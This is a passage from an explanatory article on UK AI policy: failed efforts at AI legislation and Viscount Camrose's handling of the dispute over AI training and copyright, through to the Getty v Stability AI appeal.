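Labour won the election in July 2024 but did not bring in the law it had promised. Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. It had its first reading, a formality without debate, and UK Parliament lists no later stage in that session. In February 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) still called for a law covering all sectors.

Later that year, ministers began to sound more willing to regulate. In September, a government spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But in October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese,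 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

That month the government turned to a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and that he was considering how the bill could better protect essential services. The government then proposed a new clause. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to a comment piece by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause was much closer to binding regulation than anything Camrose had proposed, but it amended a cyber security bill and was not the AI law Labour had promised.

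On 18 November 2026, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps. For example, the government had no statutory power to get access to models, and companies had no general duty to report serious incidents. Holmes's bill, which he wrote mainly for AI in everyday use, would have left many of these gaps open. It provided for independent audits, but it did not require companies to report incidents or give anyone an express power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

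The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials feared that a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American models, a motive close to the one Fairfax had suspected in 2024.

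Camrose had wanted to wait until the government understood the risks better. Reynolds's objection would still apply however much evidence the institute gave the government about them. The objection has some force for frontier models, since American and Chinese companies develop most of them and could withhold them from Britain, but much less for most of what Holmes proposed, such as telling customers when a British company is using AI. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

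## What did he do about AI training and copyright?

Viscount Camrose tried to settle the dispute over AI training by getting AI developers and rights holders to agree a voluntary code. The talks failed, and he left office before the government proposed an alternative. He told Parliament several times that copying a work without permission generally infringes copyright, but would not commit the government to a formal statement of how that rule applies to AI. British courts have still not decided the question.

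### Copying, licences and exceptions

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of data, much of it from the web and often including books, music, artwork and photographs, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *I still haven’t found what I’m looking for* explains. Training on a work involves copying it, which requires a licence (the owner's permission, usually for a fee) unless the law makes an exception. Britain has an exception for text and data mining, in which a computer analyses copied works for patterns, but it covers only non-commercial research.

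In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) proposed extending this exception to all commercial mining. Creative businesses objected, and the government dropped the plan in March 2023, the month Camrose took office (DLA Piper's *AI and copyright* (2024)). It promised a code of practice by the summer instead. The IPO's talks on the code began only in June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code*, so the deadline was unrealistic.

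The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which questioned Camrose that November, heard from both sides. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), sets out their arguments. Rights holders wanted developers to ask permission before using their work and to pay for it. The Financial Times said there were legal ways to access its content, which developers had chosen not to use. DMG Media feared that AI tools built on its news could make commercially funded journalism impossible to produce.

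OpenAI replied that it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI said that limiting the training data would produce worse or more biased models. Stability AI added that requiring licences would drive development to more permissive countries, and it preferred an opt-out system, in which developers may use a work unless the owner objects. The Publishers' Licensing Services thought this impractical, because a model cannot easily unlearn what it has already been trained on.

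They also disagreed about the law as it stood. Microsoft argued that mining public, lawfully accessed works was not infringement, because copyright does not protect ideas. A finished model contains statistical patterns derived from the works and may not contain the works themselves. But the developer may well make temporary copies while training it, and Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright specialist at Brunel University London, told the committee that the exceptions for temporary copies were too narrow to cover large language models.

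### What he said the law was

Speaking for the government in the Lords on 24 July 2023, Camrose said that under existing law "copying works in order to extract data from them ...", unless the copying "is permitted under a licence or exception". He said he would not comment on the litigation under way over exactly what the exceptions allowed (Hansard).

On 28 November, Lord Foster of Bath asked him the same question. Camrose repeated the general rule that, without the owner's permission or an exception, "if you are copying a copyrighted piece of material, you are infringing that". But he called this "a very general position" and said the answer "can vary a great deal" depending on the model, because copyright covers creative content but not "the data or the information within" it. Baroness Stowell, the chair, asked whether the government would formally publish its interpretation. Camrose said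 he worried about committing to a statement because one that fitted one use of a work might not fit another (Communications and Digital Committee).

Camrose was right that copyright does not protect information. A newspaper owns the copyright in its match report, but not in the score. However, a developer normally has to copy the report to extract the score, and he had said in July that such copying would infringe. The distinction between information and the wording that conveys it matters more to a model's output than to the copying done to train it.

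The July statement was useful to rights holders because, if developers needed licences, they would have to negotiate. The PPA, a publishers' trade body, reported it to members as confirmation of the government's position. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told the committee that the IPO's talks would fail unless the government and the technology companies explicitly acknowledged how copyright law applied. The November answer helped developers more, because a company that had not paid could say that even the minister thought how the law applied depended on the model. Neither statement gave developers an exception, and Camrose never said they had one.

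### The talks on a voluntary code

In October 2023 someone in Parliament asked when the code would arrive, but Camrose's department sent no substantive answer before the parliamentary session ended (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023)). On 14 November the Earl of Devon asked what the government was doing to ensure technology companies sought rights holders' informed consent. Camrose said he had met the Creative Industries Council the day before and that officials were meeting both sides regularly. He admitted that progress was slow because of disagreements over how to interpret the law in several countries, but he remained convinced that there was "a landing zone for all parties", meaning terms everyone could accept (Parallel Parliament).

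Two weeks later he told the committee that he had hoped to have the code by the end of the year, but the participants had asked him to wait until they had argued it out properly. He did not want "an endless talking shop", and said that if they could not agree, the government would look at other means. These might include legislation, "but I very much hope we will not have to go there".

On 6 February 2024, the government announced in its White Paper response that the working group would not be able to agree an effective code. Mishcon de Reya was not surprised, given how far apart the two sides were. Camrose's approach had also given developers little reason to compromise. They already had the works, and he had told them he hoped not to legislate. Conway had asked for a "legislative handbrake" in case the talks broke down.

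### Baroness Harding's challenge

At the November hearing, Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked him why voluntary agreements should be best for large language models. Other kinds of copyright infringement also cross borders, she said, and one could have argued in each case that innovation would move overseas. But in all those areas, she said, people had found that they needed "law that is black and white".

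Camrose called this "an absolutely fair point" in principle, but said AI differed because it could copy a great deal of information quickly and cheaply, so the same risk of infringement arose "many millions of times faster". He added that someone who intended to infringe could quite easily train a model in another country.

His first reason supports Harding's case better than his own, because rights holders need clear law more urgently if infringement is happening millions of times faster. His point about training abroad is stronger, because British copyright law does not generally apply to copying in other countries. But a company that would move its training to escape a law could just as easily decline to sign a voluntary code. He needed a rule for models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, and he did not propose one.

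### The committee's criticism and his last months in office

The committee reported on 2 February 2024. It was disappointed that the government could not say what it understood the law to be, and quoted Camrose's remark that the government was "waiting for the courts' interpretation". He had withdrawn that remark later in the same hearing. When Baroness Featherstone said that copyright owners could not wait for the cases, he replied that he had not meant to suggest the government was waiting for them either. But without a code or an official interpretation of the law, only the courts could give an answer.

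The committee did not think it was practical to wait for the courts. Rob Sherman of Meta had told it that the issue would take "a decade or more" to work through the courts, and judges might decide cases on narrow grounds. Members concluded that it was unfair for technology companies to make large profits from other people's work without permission or payment. They wanted the government to publish its view on whether the law protected rights holders enough, and to set out options, including new legislation, if the talks had not succeeded by spring.

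Camrose answered two written questions about copyright that month, after the code had failed. Both times he said the government would "soon set out further proposals" (Parallel Parliament). In March, during the debate on Lord Holmes's bill, he again promised an update soon.

Donelan sent the government's reply to the committee on 17 April (Donelan 2024). In it, the government welcomed licensing deals between some publishers and AI companies, and noted that collective licensing, in which one body grants licences for many owners, could provide data on a large scale (Copyright Agency's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on Gen AI* (2024)). The government did not give the view on the law that the committee had asked for. The Publishers Association said the reply made no "tangible commitments" to protect the creative industries (The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response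 to Lords AI report*).

Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating". She compared the £400 million for the AI Safety Institute with the "failed series of roundtables" on copyright. The government had said it did not want to prejudice court cases. Stowell replied that nothing prevented it from saying whether it meant to clarify the law, and that its reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

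A week later Lord Holmes asked Camrose in the Lords why the government was content for creators' work to be "so disrespected and unprotected". Camrose said the government was "far from content", but that no country had found a satisfactory solution. He added that any country that made rules would see the work "simply offshored elsewhere". He was firmer about the law than in November, saying that "any unauthorised use or copying" of copyright material was an infringement, subject to a range of exceptions (Hansard (2024)).

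He also predicted that the eventual solution would combine changes to copyright legislation, some use of technology, and international standards. By May he was listing legislation first, whereas in November he had wanted only such legislation as "we absolutely have to put in". Donelan was moving the same way, and wrote to Stowell on 16 May that the copyright framework might need "legal clarification" (UK Parliament). Parliament dissolved two weeks later, before the government had published the proposals Camrose had been promising since February.

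### Transparency and technical fixes

Camrose was more open to transparency than to legislation. Rights holders cannot see the training data, so they often cannot tell whether a developer has used their work, which makes it hard to sue or ask for payment. When Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill suggested letting them check, perhaps through an independent auditor, he said he would "certainly consider looking at that one". He would not promise a legal duty, preferring to "test, iterate" and decide on the evidence. In written answers in February 2024, he said that greater transparency from developers had "an important role to play", and in April the government told the committee it would work out what was technically feasible and proportionate.

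On 9 May he stressed that transparency was difficult because of computer science, not law, since true transparency would mean processing very large quantities of data. Google DeepMind had told the committee much the same. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, had answered that developers built these systems themselves and should have included record-keeping from the start. A complete list of every work in a training set may be hard to produce, but a company could more easily record which websites and datasets it copies, and even that would help a publisher decide whether to complain.

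He was cautious about technical fixes. He mentioned automated watermarks, which people cannot see but an AI can, and said that Google and Adobe were among those working on the technology. But he was not "particularly comfortable" with relying on technology alone. That caution was sensible, because a developer whose software detects from a watermark that a picture has an owner can still use it without paying.

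### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

The Labour government revived the idea that the Conservatives had shelved. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on plans that included a broad exception for commercial AI training, as Holmes explains on his website. Copyright owners who objected would have had to opt out. Baroness Kidron, who had supported Holmes's bill, responded by trying to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then in the Lords. Peers backed her first amendments by 145 votes to 126 in January 2025 (Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025)). Her main demand became a legal duty on developers to be open about the works they used.

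The Commons rejected the Lords' amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses ("ping-pong"). By then Camrose was speaking for the opposition. On 2 June he said that Kidron had made "an increasingly powerful case" and urged ministers to accept the latest version of her amendment, which would have required them to bring forward a draft bill. But he added that a responsible opposition could not keep ping-pong going and must in the end respect the elected House (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). This was a conventional position for an opposition front bench in the Lords, but it meant that ministers could win by continuing to reject the amendments.

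Two days later he called the government's handling of the matter "reprehensible" and said that uncertainty over AI and copyright was damaging both creative businesses and AI labs. He was right about the uncertainty, but his own government had left it unresolved, and Stowell had warned him in May 2024 that "problematic business models" were becoming normal while it continued.

The bill became law that month without Kidron's duty. Ministers offered a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, and agreed that it would cover models trained overseas. The minister said Camrose and others had raised this issue (Hansard). The government had also changed its view of the existing law. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, now called the law "very certain", but also "not fit for purpose".

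### Getty v Stability AI

In November 2023 Camrose singled out one case that the government needed to watch. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, was suing Stability AI over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025 (High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025)), but did not decide the question that he and the committee had argued about. Getty had dropped its training claim by the end of the trial because it accepted there was no evidence of any training in Britain (Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*).

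That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found for Stability AI, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about early versions of the model (CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

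The judge decided the case on narrow grounds, as the committee had warned might happen. Getty's main claim failed because the training took place abroad, which Camrose had also warned about.

In March 2026 the committee returned to the subject and concluded that Britain's copyright framework was not out of date. It blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency (SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026)). It noted that no British court had yet ruled on whether training on copyright works without a licence infringes the owner's right to control copying (PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*). The government published its response on 15 May, according to UK Parliament's *AI and copyright* (2025).

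The judge had allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad could be liable for bringing it into Britain, and Camrose's main objection to clear British rules would be much weaker. If Getty loses, making such developers liable would probably take an Act of Parliament. Neither result would decide whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright, because that claim is no longer part of the case.
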